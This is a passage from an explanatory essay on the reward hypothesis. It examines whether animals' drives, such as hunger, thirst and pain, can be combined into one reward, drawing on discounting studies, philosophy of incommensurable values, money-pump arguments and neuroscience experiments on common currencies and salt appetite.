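If the two objectives have the same discount factor, the contradiction disappears and an ordinary weighted sum works. A defender of the single reward might argue that an animal's drives should share a discount factor. If a squirrel discounts the future because it may be killed by a hawk, that risk lowers the value of future food and water equally. Pitis raises a related possibility, an "objective" time preference that would apply to everyone, and leaves it for future work.

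### One number that depends on the past

His own solution is to let the weights change with the agent's history. After every step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. Work and play both start with a weight of 1. After a day their weights are 0.9 and 0.5, so on the second morning work is worth 0.27 and play is worth 0.25. The agent used these same values when it made its plan, so it now goes to work as planned.

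The result is still a single reward with a single discount factor. With a joint discount factor of 0.9 and a constant reward of 0.3 for work, the reward for play is 0.50 on the first day, 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third, and the discounted totals match the four values in the table. The state needs one extra number per objective to record how far that objective's weight has fallen relative to the joint discount. A state that contained the whole history could grow exponentially with the history's length.

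Vamplew and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that no single signal could combine pain and hunger. A single number that depends on the past can combine them, even if they have different discount factors. But Silver and colleagues' claim that a scalar reward can represent different trade-offs over time holds for such drives only if the state includes the necessary record of the past.

In this example, the record only needs to count days, because the weights depend only on how many have passed. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, studied an agent that acts for several people with different constant discount factors and maximises the sum of their returns. They proved that the agent needs to know only the current state and the number of steps so far, counted up to some finite limit.

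They illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who jointly own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. An expansion would cost each of them $1 million once and raise their yearly earnings to $6 million each. They receive identical payments, but Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Expanding at once is therefore worth $11 million to Alice and $2 million to Bob, while never expanding is worth $9 million to Alice and $4.5 million to Bob. The total is highest, at about $14.1 million, if they wait exactly two years and then expand, which neither would choose alone. Two drives could thus value every event alike and still have to keep track of time to reach the best compromise.

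After enough steps, the agent in this model follows the plan that is best for the most patient person, because everyone else's weight has shrunk so far that their preferences only break ties. Pitis's agent has the same problem. On the twenty-first day, the reward for play is less than a hundred-thousandth of what it was on the first. If pain were the drive with the lower discount factor, a squirrel that kept to its first plan would soon leave thorns in its paws.

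Pitis acknowledges this drawback and calls it a first-period dictatorship, since the preferences of the first day decide everything that follows. He also leaves the joint discount factor undetermined and regards the choice as a normative question. He suggests two compromises that give up a little consistency. The agent could reset its weights every so many steps. This loses less than it might seem to, because playing once and then working for 30 days is already worth about 3.09, more than always working, whatever happens afterwards. Or the weights could drift back gradually towards their starting values, which he calls historical discounting. An animal would presumably need something like the reset, so that pain returns to its full weight after each new injury.

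### Do people discount different rewards at different rates?

The theorem matters for animals only if their drives have different discount factors. Most of the evidence on this comes from people choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

In *Differences in Discounting Behavior and Brain Responses for Food and Money Reward*, Markman, Saruco and colleagues (2024) compared how 28 healthy adults discounted delayed food and money, after asking them not to eat for four hours. Each participant picked a savoury food (schnitzel or fries) and a sweet one (a chocolate bar or strawberry cake), then made hypothetical choices between some amount now and 40 units later. A unit was a euro or a portion of food, and the delay ranged from two days to a year. The immediate offer started at 20 units and went up or down after each choice, so that five choices approximated the amount at which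 the person was indifferent. A form of exponential discounting fitted the choices best for both rewards, but the estimated discount rate was higher for food.

This looks like two discount factors in one person, but there are other explanations. Markman and colleagues suggest that people may discount food more because it perishes. If nuts rot in storage, the state can include that without a second discount factor. The model also assumed that value is proportional to amount, but forty portions of strawberry cake are probably not worth twice as much as twenty. If the value of food rose with the square root of the number of portions, a person who discounted food and money at the same true rate would appear to discount food twice as steeply.

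Other studies mostly support this. According to the review *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, people consistently discount food more steeply than money. In *Drinking status but not acute alcohol consumption influences delay discounting*, the average discounting score was 0.5 for alcohol and 0.3 for money. One exception is *Hoarders Only Discount Consumables and Are More Patient for Money*, in which people with little tendency to hoard discounted money, pens and snacks at similar rates.

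Hunger seems to change discount rates as well. The review *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* describes an experiment by Skrynka and Vincent, who tested 50 students twice, once after a recent meal and once after a ten-hour fast. Fasting made the students discount food, money and music downloads more steeply. The standardised effect was 1.73 for food, about twice that for money (0.84) or music (0.83). The effect on food needn't mean that the students were more impatient, since a hungry student has good reason to want food now and expects to be no hungrier than usual in a month. A single reward can represent this, as it did the thorn, if the state includes hunger. But this doesn't explain the effect on money and music.

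The closest evidence on pain is about losses of money. *Are Impulsive Decisions Always Irrational?* reports Thaler's estimate that people discount gains at three to ten times the rate at which they discount losses. If the same were true of pain, an animal would discount future pain less steeply than future food, even though pain is the more urgent of the two when it comes. All of this evidence is indirect, because money is not a drive and none of these experiments compares hunger with thirst or pain in the same animal.

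People also reverse their preferences as time passes, much as Pitis's agent does. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains that only exponential discounting keeps preferences consistent over time. Two drives with different discount factors would produce reversals. If the drives have daily discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and count equally, a reward's average weight is 1 today, 0.70 tomorrow, 0.53 in two days and 0.43 in three. The weight falls by 30% over the first day of delay but only about 19% over the third. A single reward with hyperbolic discounting, under which value falls quickly at first and more slowly later, gives a similar curve. Reversals are therefore evidence against a Markov reward, but we can't tell from reversals alone how many drives are involved.

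## Are some drives incommensurable?

A reward that depends on the past can combine drives with different discount factors, but only if the animal has a ranking of its options for the reward to represent. Vamplew and colleagues doubt that people always have one. They describe people's moral and life objectives as "irreducible and irreconcilable", and write that moral intuitions seem to come from "incommensurable" values. Philosophers use "incommensurable" in several senses, not all of which cause trouble for a single reward.

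### Three meanings of one word

Two goods are literally *incommensurable* if no common unit measures them both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers use the word for goods that people can rank but not measure. For example, oatmeal may clearly be a better breakfast than cereal, though nobody can say how much better. A squirrel's food and water might be like this. That wouldn't weaken the case for a single reward, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's method builds its scale from the squirrel's preferences, not from anything nuts and water have in common.

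The philosopher Joseph Raz uses "incommensurable" in a stronger sense, for two goods when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. *Incomparable* is a clearer word for such goods, although the philosopher Ruth Chang reserves it for goods between which no positive relation holds. Goods that are incomparable in Raz's sense are a problem for a single reward signal, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

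James Griffin also used "incommensurable" for goods that outrank others. In *trumping*, his term, any amount of one good, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. In a weaker version, enough of one good outranks any amount of the other. A single number can represent the weaker version. Suppose the first berry is worth 1 to the squirrel and each further berry is worth half as much as the one before. The berries can never add up to 2, so one nut worth 2 beats any number of them. Trumping is harder to represent because its strict lexicographic priority breaks the continuity axiom, but the agent still ranks every pair of options.

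Raz's example of money and companionship shows how incomparability differs from priority. Many people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz denies that this indignation shows companionship outranks money, because then people who choose money over companionship would be acting against reason. In his view, refusing to put a price on companionship is part of what makes a person capable of it, and someone who does put a price on it has chosen a different kind of life. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

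### The small-improvement argument

Raz also imagines a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary would improve the legal career and so make it better than the musical one. But the person may still be unable to rank them, and in that case the two careers were not equally good to begin with.

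Chang named this the small-improvement argument, but versions about preferences are older. R. Duncan Luce presented one in 1958 and attributed it to Howard Raiffa. The argument relies on the judgement that slightly improving one option does not make it better than the other, and philosophers disagree about what explains that judgement.

Perhaps neither of the two careers is better than the other, they are not equal either, and no other relation between them could guide a choice.

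In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. She holds that neither was more creative and that they were not equally creative, but that they are still comparable. She calls them *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her argument starts with a sculptor so uncreative that Mozart clearly surpasses him, then moves through slightly more creative sculptors up to Michelangelo. She thinks that one small difference of a single kind cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". A similar argument would show that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains you remove, one at a time.

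*Vagueness.* Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. John Broome and others think that "better" has borderline cases of the same kind. On their view, one of the three ordinary relations holds between the careers, but it is indeterminate which. Broome also argues that vagueness and incomparability exclude each other, though his argument depends on a principle that other philosophers have challenged with many counterexamples.

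The careers may have a definite ranking that the person does not know. Suppose a legal career is worth 10 and the person knows only that a musical career is worth between 5 and 15. Raising the legal career's value to 11 would still leave them unsure which is better.

If the explanation is ignorance, a complete ranking exists and a single reward can represent it, although the agent may have to learn the ranking. If the explanation is vagueness, there are many complete rankings, one for each way of making "better" precise, and no fact about which is correct. If the explanation is parity or the absence of any relation, there is no complete ranking for a reward to represent.

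### A set of utility functions

The completeness axiom allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but not to lack any preference relation between them. Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with the virtues of justice and mercy. Without completeness, the procedure that gave the squirrel its utilities no longer works. Suppose the squirrel prefers a certain drink to a gamble on the best day when the chance of winning is below 0.4, and prefers the gamble when the chance is above 0.7. In between, it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. No probability makes the two options equally good to the squirrel, so the drink has a range instead of a single utility. Adding information to the state does not help, because the squirrel lacks the preference even within a single state.

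Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who founded the theory, found it "very dubious" that the completeness axiom is a suitable idealisation (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). The economist Robert Aumann thought that this axiom, like the others, describes people inaccurately, but he also found it hard to accept as a standard for rational choice. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), he developed a theory without it. He acknowledged in a 1964 correction that one theorem was false as stated, but showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

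*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* uses a later version of this idea, which Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok published in 2004. As *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes it, an agent has a set U of utility functions and weakly prefers one gamble to another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility:

A ≽ B if and only if 𝔼[u(A)] ≥ 𝔼[u(B)] for every u in U

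If U contains a single function, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose instead that the squirrel values a drink at between half a nut and two nuts, but its preferences don't determine an exact value within that range. The table scores four days at both extremes.

| Day | Nuts | Drinks | Score if a drink is worth ½ nut | Score if a drink is worth 2 nuts | Compared with day A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
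| A | 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 | – |
| B | 6 | 2 | 7 | 10 | no ranking |
| B+ | 7 | 2 | 8 | 11 | no ranking |
| C | 9 | 2 | 10 | 13 | better |

Day B+ has one more nut than B and is better than B at any exchange rate, yet neither ranks above or below A. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. A large enough improvement, as in C, does put a day above A. Only the extreme exchange rates need checking, because a day that scores higher at both also scores higher at every rate in between.

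Giving each day a range of scores would lose some of this information. B would have the range 7 to 10 and B+ the range 8 to 11. These overlap, so a rule that ranked one day above another only when its whole range was higher would not rank B+ above B. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues on separate grounds that intervals of value cannot represent parity.

McCarthy and colleagues worked out when a set of utility functions can represent preferences over gambles. If the gambles involve only finitely many outcomes, such a set exists if and only if the preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity. These conditions may not be sufficient when the space of options is infinite and complicated enough.

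Each value of a drink, measured in nuts, corresponds to an ordinary Markov reward for the squirrel. One reward gives 1 for a nut and ½ for a drink, and another gives 1 for a nut and 2 for a drink. A vector of these two rewards represents the squirrel's preferences exactly if one day counts as better only when it scores at least as high on both entries and higher on one. No scalar reward can represent them exactly. For example, a scalar reward that gave 1 for a nut and 1 for a drink would preserve every preference the squirrel has, but it would add some it lacks, such as preferring B+ to A and being indifferent between B and A.

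Keeping independence can lead an agent to prefer a gamble even though it prefers none of the possible outcomes to what it already has. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes a consumer without a settled exchange rate between apples and oranges. Similarly, suppose the squirrel is offered an even chance of either gaining 3 nuts and losing 2 drinks or losing 2 nuts and gaining 3 drinks. It prefers neither trade to staying as it is. But the gamble brings half a nut and half a drink on average, so every utility function in the set ranks it above staying put. Lederman finds this implausible and proposes a theory that gives up independence instead. His objection seems strongest for a gamble the squirrel faces once, since a squirrel that faces it every day will probably end up with more food and more water.

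Completeness is one of the five axioms behind a Markov reward, so Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan conclude that a reward function can encode only goals whose outcomes are all comparable and commensurable. Their examples of incomparability and incommensurability are happiness versus justice, and a walk on the beach versus breakfast. They do not want the field to abandon reward, but they recommend knowing what a designer gives up by writing down a reward function, and being open to other ways of describing goals.

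### Does acting reveal a ranking?

A natural reply is that an agent has to act. A squirrel halfway up the hill goes up, goes down or stays put, and its choice seems to show which option it ranks highest.

Lederman distinguishes preferences as psychological states, which may well have gaps, from *revealed* preferences, which an observer infers from choices and which have none. If the squirrel chooses A over B+, this shows that it did not prefer B+, but not that it ranked A higher. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a *maximal* one, which is not worse than any alternative. Neither A nor B+ is optimal for the squirrel, but both are maximal, so it can take either without acting against its preferences.

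Forcing people to choose can therefore make them appear to rank options they cannot compare. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the people who supply preference data for training AI systems generally have to pick one of two options and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. This can make a fully rational person appear to reason badly.

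Gaps in preference may still show in behaviour. Lederman notes that economists have used incomplete preferences to explain why people stick with what they have. A squirrel that changes course only for something it prefers would keep A when B+ became available, and would keep B+ when A became available. No ranking of the days alone produces both choices. A defender of the single reward can include what the squirrel already has in the state and add a bonus for keeping it. A single reward can then describe both choices, but the bonus represents the lack of a preference as a preference.

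If the squirrel instead always broke its ties by treating a drink as worth one nut, its choices would be exactly those of a scalar maximiser. The reply from action is therefore good support for describing a consistent animal by one reward, but it provides little evidence about whether the animal has a single scale inside.

### Losing nuts by trading

Another reply is that an agent with gaps in its ranking can lose by trading. Suppose the squirrel is due to have day B+, with 7 nuts and 2 drinks, and someone offers it day A instead. It has no preference between them, so it may accept. Someone then offers it day B, with 6 nuts and 2 drinks. It has no preference between A and B either, so it may accept again, and it ends up with the same number of drinks and one nut fewer than it would have had on day B+.

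The trader can repeat this, each round giving the squirrel 2 drinks for 3 nuts and then 2 nuts for 2 drinks. The squirrel loses on the first trade if a drink is worth ½ nut and gains if a drink is worth 2 nuts, and the reverse is true of the second trade, so it never has a preference against either. After ten trades, the squirrel has 2 nuts and 2 drinks.

Philosophers call such a sequence a *money pump*. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the most extensive version of the argument is by Johan Gustafsson (2022), who uses a money pump to defend completeness and then uses completeness to defend transitivity, independence and continuity. A rebuttal of the money pump for completeness would therefore also weaken his defense of the other three.

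Elliott Thornley (2023) offered such an answer, which Sami Petersen (2023) developed into a formal rule. The agent should never accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. The squirrel may trade B+ for A, but it must then refuse B, which is worse than B+. It can still accept C, which is better than B+. The trader gains nothing under this rule, even though the squirrel never has to decide what a drink is worth.

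The rule requires memory. A squirrel that has day A should refuse B if it once gave up B+, but may accept B if it was never offered B+. Because the right choice depends on the options the squirrel has already passed up, the rule is not Markov unless the state records them.

The rule also makes the squirrel's preferences look more complete in a single run than they are. A squirrel that gives up B+ for A and then refuses B behaves as if a drink were worth two nuts. On another day, the same squirrel could keep B+ and refuse A, as if a drink were worth half a nut. An observer could fit a scalar reward to either day's choices, but no fixed value for a drink would fit both.

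Others answer the pump by appealing to commitment. Broome holds that someone who chose law over music has also chosen it over any lesser musical career, and should stick with law unless they reject the earlier choice. Chang holds that a person who picks between options on a par can create a new reason to keep to the one they picked. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that constantly switching careers amounts to having none. An animal could get much the same protection from a simple tendency to finish what it has started, since one that keeps turning back between nuts up a tree and water below reaches neither.

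The money pump is an argument about what a rational agent ought to prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that many decision theorists require only that an agent's preferences be *coherently extendible*, meaning that someone could fill in the gaps without contradiction. The squirrel meets that standard, since any price between half a nut and two nuts would fill its gaps. The money pump doesn't show whether real squirrels have gaps. Selection would tend to remove gaps that regularly made animals lose food, but few animals meet anyone who knows their preferences and could exploit them through trades.

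### From justice to thirst

Vamplew and colleagues use "incommensurable" for people's moral values, which they say differ between supporters of different political parties. They describe hunger and thirst as having an exchange rate that changes with context. Drives with a changing exchange rate are still comparable, as in Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model, where food and water have an exchange rate in every state. Hunger and thirst would be incomparable if, within one state, an animal had no exchange rate between food and water.

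Food and water also have an agreed basis for comparison, which justice and mercy may lack. Chang, quoted by Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length. People who disagree about justice and mercy often disagree about which respect matters. Nuts and water both affect a squirrel's chance of living long enough to breed, and any two chances are either equal or one is higher. The options are therefore comparable in their effect on fitness, but the squirrel's brain might not compare them. Gaps could remain where two options seldom occur together, or where the wrong choice does little harm.

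The reasons philosophers give for incomparability among human values mostly do not carry over to animal drives. Raz's account of companionship depends on people's beliefs and shared conventions. Elizabeth Anderson argues that some comparisons have no truth value, either because they would serve no purpose, as with ranking all works of art, or because it makes sense to leave room for whims, as on a free Sunday. But a hungry and thirsty squirrel has a pressing reason to compare nuts with water.

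The small-improvement argument is also harder to apply to an animal. A person can report that neither career seems better, but we have to infer a squirrel's preferences from its choices. Suppose it takes the nuts on half of its trials and the water on the other half, and adding half a nut leaves the proportions unchanged. The squirrel might have no ranking, but it might also have failed to notice the extra half-nut, or have a definite ranking that its noisy senses obscure. For an animal, these last two explanations seem at least as plausible as a gap in its preferences.

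The argument is strongest for people, who are also evolved animals. If someone has no ranking of justice against mercy, even after reflection and with all the facts, then no scalar reward represents what that person wants, and the reward hypothesis fails for that person's goals. The reward-is-enough hypothesis could still be true, because a child could learn to care about both justice and mercy from a single reward signal, for instance through the approval of others, without learning how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

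## Do animals trade their drives off in one currency?

A hungry squirrel that sees a hawk near the nut trees can set out or stay in its nest. A squirrel that stays would go if there were enough extra nuts or if the hawk were far enough away. An experimenter who finds many of these switching points can check whether they fit on one scale of value. To find out whether the squirrel's brain uses such a scale, the experimenter also has to record from its neurons.

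### Why an animal might need one scale

In *The behavioural final common path* (1975), David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued that animals must compare their drives on a common scale because they have to choose between actions. The physiologist Charles Sherrington had used "final common path" for the nerve cells through which every influence on a muscle has to pass, and McFarland and Sibly applied the idea to whole activities. A squirrel can't eat and flee at the same time, so its tendencies to do each must compete before it moves. Neither tendency could be the stronger if hunger were measured only in units of food and fear only in units of danger.

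This argument doesn't show that animals need a common scale, because a fixed ranking of drives, of the kind Sterelny described, also determines which drive wins. A scale is necessary only when the choice depends on how much is at stake for each drive, as when an animal will risk a small danger for a big meal but not a big danger for a small one.

In 1986 John McNamara and Alasdair Houston proposed measuring such trade-offs in a single unit, the animal's expected future reproductive success. Suppose a squirrel at dusk can stay in its nest or go out to feed, and a hawk has a 2% chance of catching it if it feeds. If the squirrel has not yet bred, we can use its chance of living until morning as a proxy for its reproductive success.

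| Squirrel | Survival if it stays in | Survival if it feeds first | Cost of the worse choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 0.50 | 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Fat | 0.98 | 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.97 | 0.01 |

The lean squirrel should feed and the fat one should stay. Hunger and fear are now in the same unit, and the last column shows how much each squirrel would lose by making the wrong choice.

Spurrett compares McNamara and Houston's claim with a similar one that Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover made in 1996, that an animal can choose in an orderly way only if the value of everything it might pursue is "represented on a single, common dimension". McNamara and Houston describe what a biologist needs in order to explain behaviour by its evolutionary advantage, whereas Shizgal and Conover describe what an animal needs in order to choose. The biologist can fill in the table above for a squirrel that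 has no notion of survival and leaves its nest whenever its stomach is empty.

### Setting one drive against another

In *Pleasure the common currency*, Cabanac (1992) complained that physiologists had no unit for comparing the drives behind eating, drinking and keeping warm, although an animal has to rank them when they conflict. He proposed pleasure as that unit. His proposal fits *alliesthesia*, a phenomenon described in the review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), in which food is more pleasant to a hungry animal, warmth to a cold one, and even seawater to one short of salt.

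Cabanac had already run experiments that put several drives in conflict. In a 1983 experiment with K. G. Johnson, rats that had enough ordinary food in a warm nest still ran through a long maze at −15 °C to reach something tastier, so they were accepting cold in return for flavour. In the same year, he and Jacques LeBlanc had people walk on a treadmill in a room that could be anywhere from 5 °C to 25 °C. In some sessions the experimenters set the slope and the walkers chose the temperature, and in others the experimenters set the temperature and the walkers chose the slope. The walkers traded exertion against cold, and they chose combinations close to those for which their separate ratings of the two sensations had the highest sum.

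The experiment with people tests Cabanac's theory better than the one with rats. The walkers' ratings measured pleasure independently of their choices, so the ratings might not have matched the choices. But Cabanac measures animals' pleasure by what they choose, so the claim that animals choose what gives them the most pleasure can't turn out false.

Conover and Shizgal measured value from rats' choices instead of ratings. They implanted electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a part of the brain where rats will work for electrical stimulation. They could set the strength of stimulation precisely and raise it until a rat chose it as often as a sugar solution. That strength measured how much the rat valued the sugar. When they offered sugar and stimulation together, the rats valued the combination more than the stimulation alone. It is hard to see how the two values could add up without a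 common unit. But the current may excite some of the same pathways as a sweet taste, in which case the rats were adding two similar rewards.

*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes and reanalyses an experiment by Lak and colleagues that compares food with drink more directly. A monkey chose between pairs of pictures, each standing for one of five rewards: 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9 ml of juice, or 0.3 or 1.5 g of banana. Its choices put all five on one scale, with the largest amount of juice first and the larger piece of banana second. This gives an exchange rate between a food and a liquid, though from only one monkey at one level of need.

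*Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues, 2025) reports that hunger and thirst changed how often eleven mice collected food and water. One tone signaled that food was available at one port, and another signaled that water was available at a second port. After a night without food, the mice collected the reward on 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials. After a night without water, they collected it on 70% of water trials and 28% of food trials. They were also quicker to reach whichever port met their need. Each trial offered only one reward, so the experiment measured how much the mice wanted food and water separately, not how much food they would have given up for a drink.

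### Do the choices fit together?

An exchange rate between two rewards is not enough to establish a single scale. If the scale is real, choices have to be transitive, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require. Choices should also satisfy the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that adding mushrooms to the menu should not change whether the squirrel prefers nuts to berries. This condition is different from the independence axiom, which concerns gambles.

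Animals sometimes break both rules. In 2001 the ecologist Thomas Waite offered gray jays raisins inside tubes, which the birds seem to find dangerous to enter. The jays preferred one raisin 28 cm inside to two at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm, but they did not prefer one at 28 cm to three at 56 cm. Melissa Bateson, Susan Healy and Andrew Hurly found that rufous hummingbirds changed their preference between two artificial flowers when a third, worse flower was available. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman found similar effects even in a slime mould, a single-celled organism with no brain that seeks food and avoids light.

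One explanation is that these animals compare options feature by feature, without giving each one an overall value. A jay comparing neighbouring tubes may find the extra depth more striking than the extra raisin. When it compares the first tube with the third, the difference between one raisin and three is harder to ignore. Such a rule takes little computation and produces good choices most of the time.

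Another explanation is that the animal's state changed between tests. In a 2004 study by Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik, starlings chose between two sources of food, and adding a third seemed to change their preference. But the third source also changed how much the birds ate. When the experimenters made the birds' intake the same with and without it, the effect went away.

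A single reward that depends on need can even produce a complete cycle. Suppose a nut gives a squirrel 3 units of food, a drink gives it 3 units of water, and a berry gives it 2 units of each. The reward is a weighted sum of food and water, and the weights depend on how hungry and thirsty the squirrel is.

| Test | Squirrel's state | Weights (food, water) | Rewards | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
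| Nut or drink | Hungry | 3, 1 | Nut 9, drink 3 | Nut |
| Drink or berry | Thirsty | 1, 3 | Drink 9, berry 8 | Drink |
| Berry or nut | Neither | 1, 1 | Berry 4, nut 3 | Berry |

An experimenter who didn't notice changes in the squirrel's state would record the squirrel choosing a nut over a drink, a drink over a berry, and a berry over a nut. Within any one state, though, the squirrel's preferences are transitive.

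Houston, McNamara and Mark Steer went further in 2007 with a model showing that an animal can violate transitivity while maximising its fitness, even if it is in the same condition at every test. If the animal expects its current options to be available again later, the pair on offer also indicates its future food supply. A squirrel that can count on a rich, safe source tomorrow has less reason to take a risk today.

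Differences in state convincingly explain the starlings' choices, because the effect disappeared when the experimenters controlled the birds' intake. To show the same for the jays and the slime mould, somebody would have to identify the relevant difference in state and remove it. The behavioural evidence supports a common scale that holds roughly for one animal in one state and fails most often when options differ in two respects at once.

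### A value signal at the moment of choice

In a 2006 study, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad looked for a common currency in the brain. They recorded from neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while the monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey is as likely to take one drop of grape juice as three drops of apple juice, then one drop of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one particular juice on offer, and some according to which juice the monkey picked. Others fired according to the value of whatever the monkey picked, so one drop of grape and three of apple produced about the same firing. If the brain uses a common currency, it should contain neurons of this last kind. But every reward in the experiment was a juice, so the monkeys were comparing flavours and amounts more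 than drives.

Studies of people cover a wider range of rewards. In *The root of all value* (2012), Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher pooled brain-imaging experiments and found that activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the value of a reward, whatever kind of reward it was. Vamplew and colleagues allow that something like a common currency might exist in this region. A serious limit of imaging is that it measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each with a great many neurons, so a block could respond to both food and money because it contains separate neurons for each. An earlier experiment by Levy and Glimcher also found areas that followed the value of only one kind of reward, including a region near the hypothalamus for food.

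In their 2021 article, *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv question whether the brain computes such values at all. An animal can choose well without them. It might learn directly which action to take in each situation, as rewards strengthen the tendencies that led to them, without estimating what anything is worth. It might also compare options feature by feature, as the jays may do. Neurons whose firing rises with value could be tracking something else that rises with it, such as attention or the vigour of the coming movement.

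If Hayden and Niv are right, researchers will not find a common currency that animals use when they choose. Their argument weakens Sutton's position much less, because an animal that strengthens tendencies directly still needs a reward to do so, and that reward could be a single number. The claim that animals choose with one signal is therefore separate from the claim that they learn from one signal. An experiment on rats and salt bears on the second claim.

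### A cue that rats had learned to avoid

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted twelve rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. When a metal lever slid out of one wall and a sound played, the rat got a dose of water three times as salty as the sea. When a second lever came out of the opposite wall with a different sound, it got sugar water. A third lever predicted nothing. The liquid came whether or not the rats pressed a lever.

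After at least fifty pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall. Robinson and Berridge then gave them injections that mimic the brain's signals of severe salt deficiency, which laboratory rats never normally experience. The next day the researchers presented the levers again, at first without any liquid.

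The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and they sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Most of them also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues, as rats do at a pleasant taste, before any salt had reached their mouths. Their response to the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever. When they later tasted the salt, they mostly showed signs of pleasure. Several days later, after their salt balance was restored, they were much less drawn to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

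The experiment was small, but the change was large and occurred in essentially every rat. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes a related result for tastes. Rats that had drunk a sour or bitter solution mixed with salt later sought out that solution when they were short of salt, even if it no longer contained any.

The standard account of learning in reinforcement learning, *temporal-difference learning*, cannot produce this behaviour if it keeps one value per cue. The animal stores a number V for each cue and corrects it after each experience:

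V ← V + α × (r + γV′ − V)

Here r is the reward, V′ is the value of the next situation, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the *reward prediction error*, which is the reward the animal got plus what it now expects, minus what it had expected. Suppose each dose of salt had a reward of −1, so the value of the salt lever settled at −1. On the test day, the injections have changed how salt would taste, but the rat hasn't tasted any since, so there has been no error. V is still −1, and the rat should avoid the lever.

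Even if it could taste the salt, it would learn slowly. If salt now brings a reward of +1 and α is 0.1, the value climbs from −1 to −0.8, then to −0.62, and becomes positive only after the seventh dose, whereas the real rats needed no doses.

Robinson and Berridge propose that the rats had stored both the salty sensation the lever predicts and how bad it had been. When the rats encountered the lever again, their brains combined the stored association with their current state to produce a new motivation. In Robinson and Berridge's equation, a factor κ represents that state and can turn a negative learned value positive. The factor has to be specific to salt, because if it had raised the value of every cue, the third lever would have become attractive too.

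Earlier experiments limit the finding. Rats newly deficient in salt often failed to perform an action that had previously brought them salt until they had tasted salt while deficient. Robinson and Berridge think that such actions depend on memories of how good the outcome was, whereas a distinct cue can take on new value at once. If so, a rat has at least two ways of valuing salt, which can produce different values.

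### Separate values for separate needs

Millidge and colleagues proposed a simple change to temporal-difference learning that makes the rats' behaviour possible. The animal keeps a separate value Vᵢ for each kind of reward, such as food, water and salt, and corrects each with its own prediction error. When it has to act, it adds up the separate values, each multiplied by a weight mᵢ for the current strength of that need:

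V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

They call the component rewards *reward bases*. In the salt experiment, the rat would learn how much salt and how much sugar to expect after each lever. With illustrative weights for the two states, the model gives the following values:

| Lever | Salt expected | Sugar expected | Normal value (weights −1, 1) | Salt-deficient value (weights 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
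| Sugar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The salt lever changes from bad to good without new learning, and the other two levers stay as they were. The weight on salt could be set by how far the body's salt level is from its set point, as need is in Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic model. The rat would then weight salt correctly in a state it had never been in.

If the weights never change, this model learns the same total value as ordinary temporal-difference learning, so an experiment can distinguish the two only if the animal's needs change between learning and acting. Millidge and colleagues found a second such case in an older experiment on rats that pressed levers for solid food or sugar. The rats first ate as much as they wanted of one reward. On the first trial afterwards, they released less dopamine when the lever for that reward appeared, before they had received it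 again.

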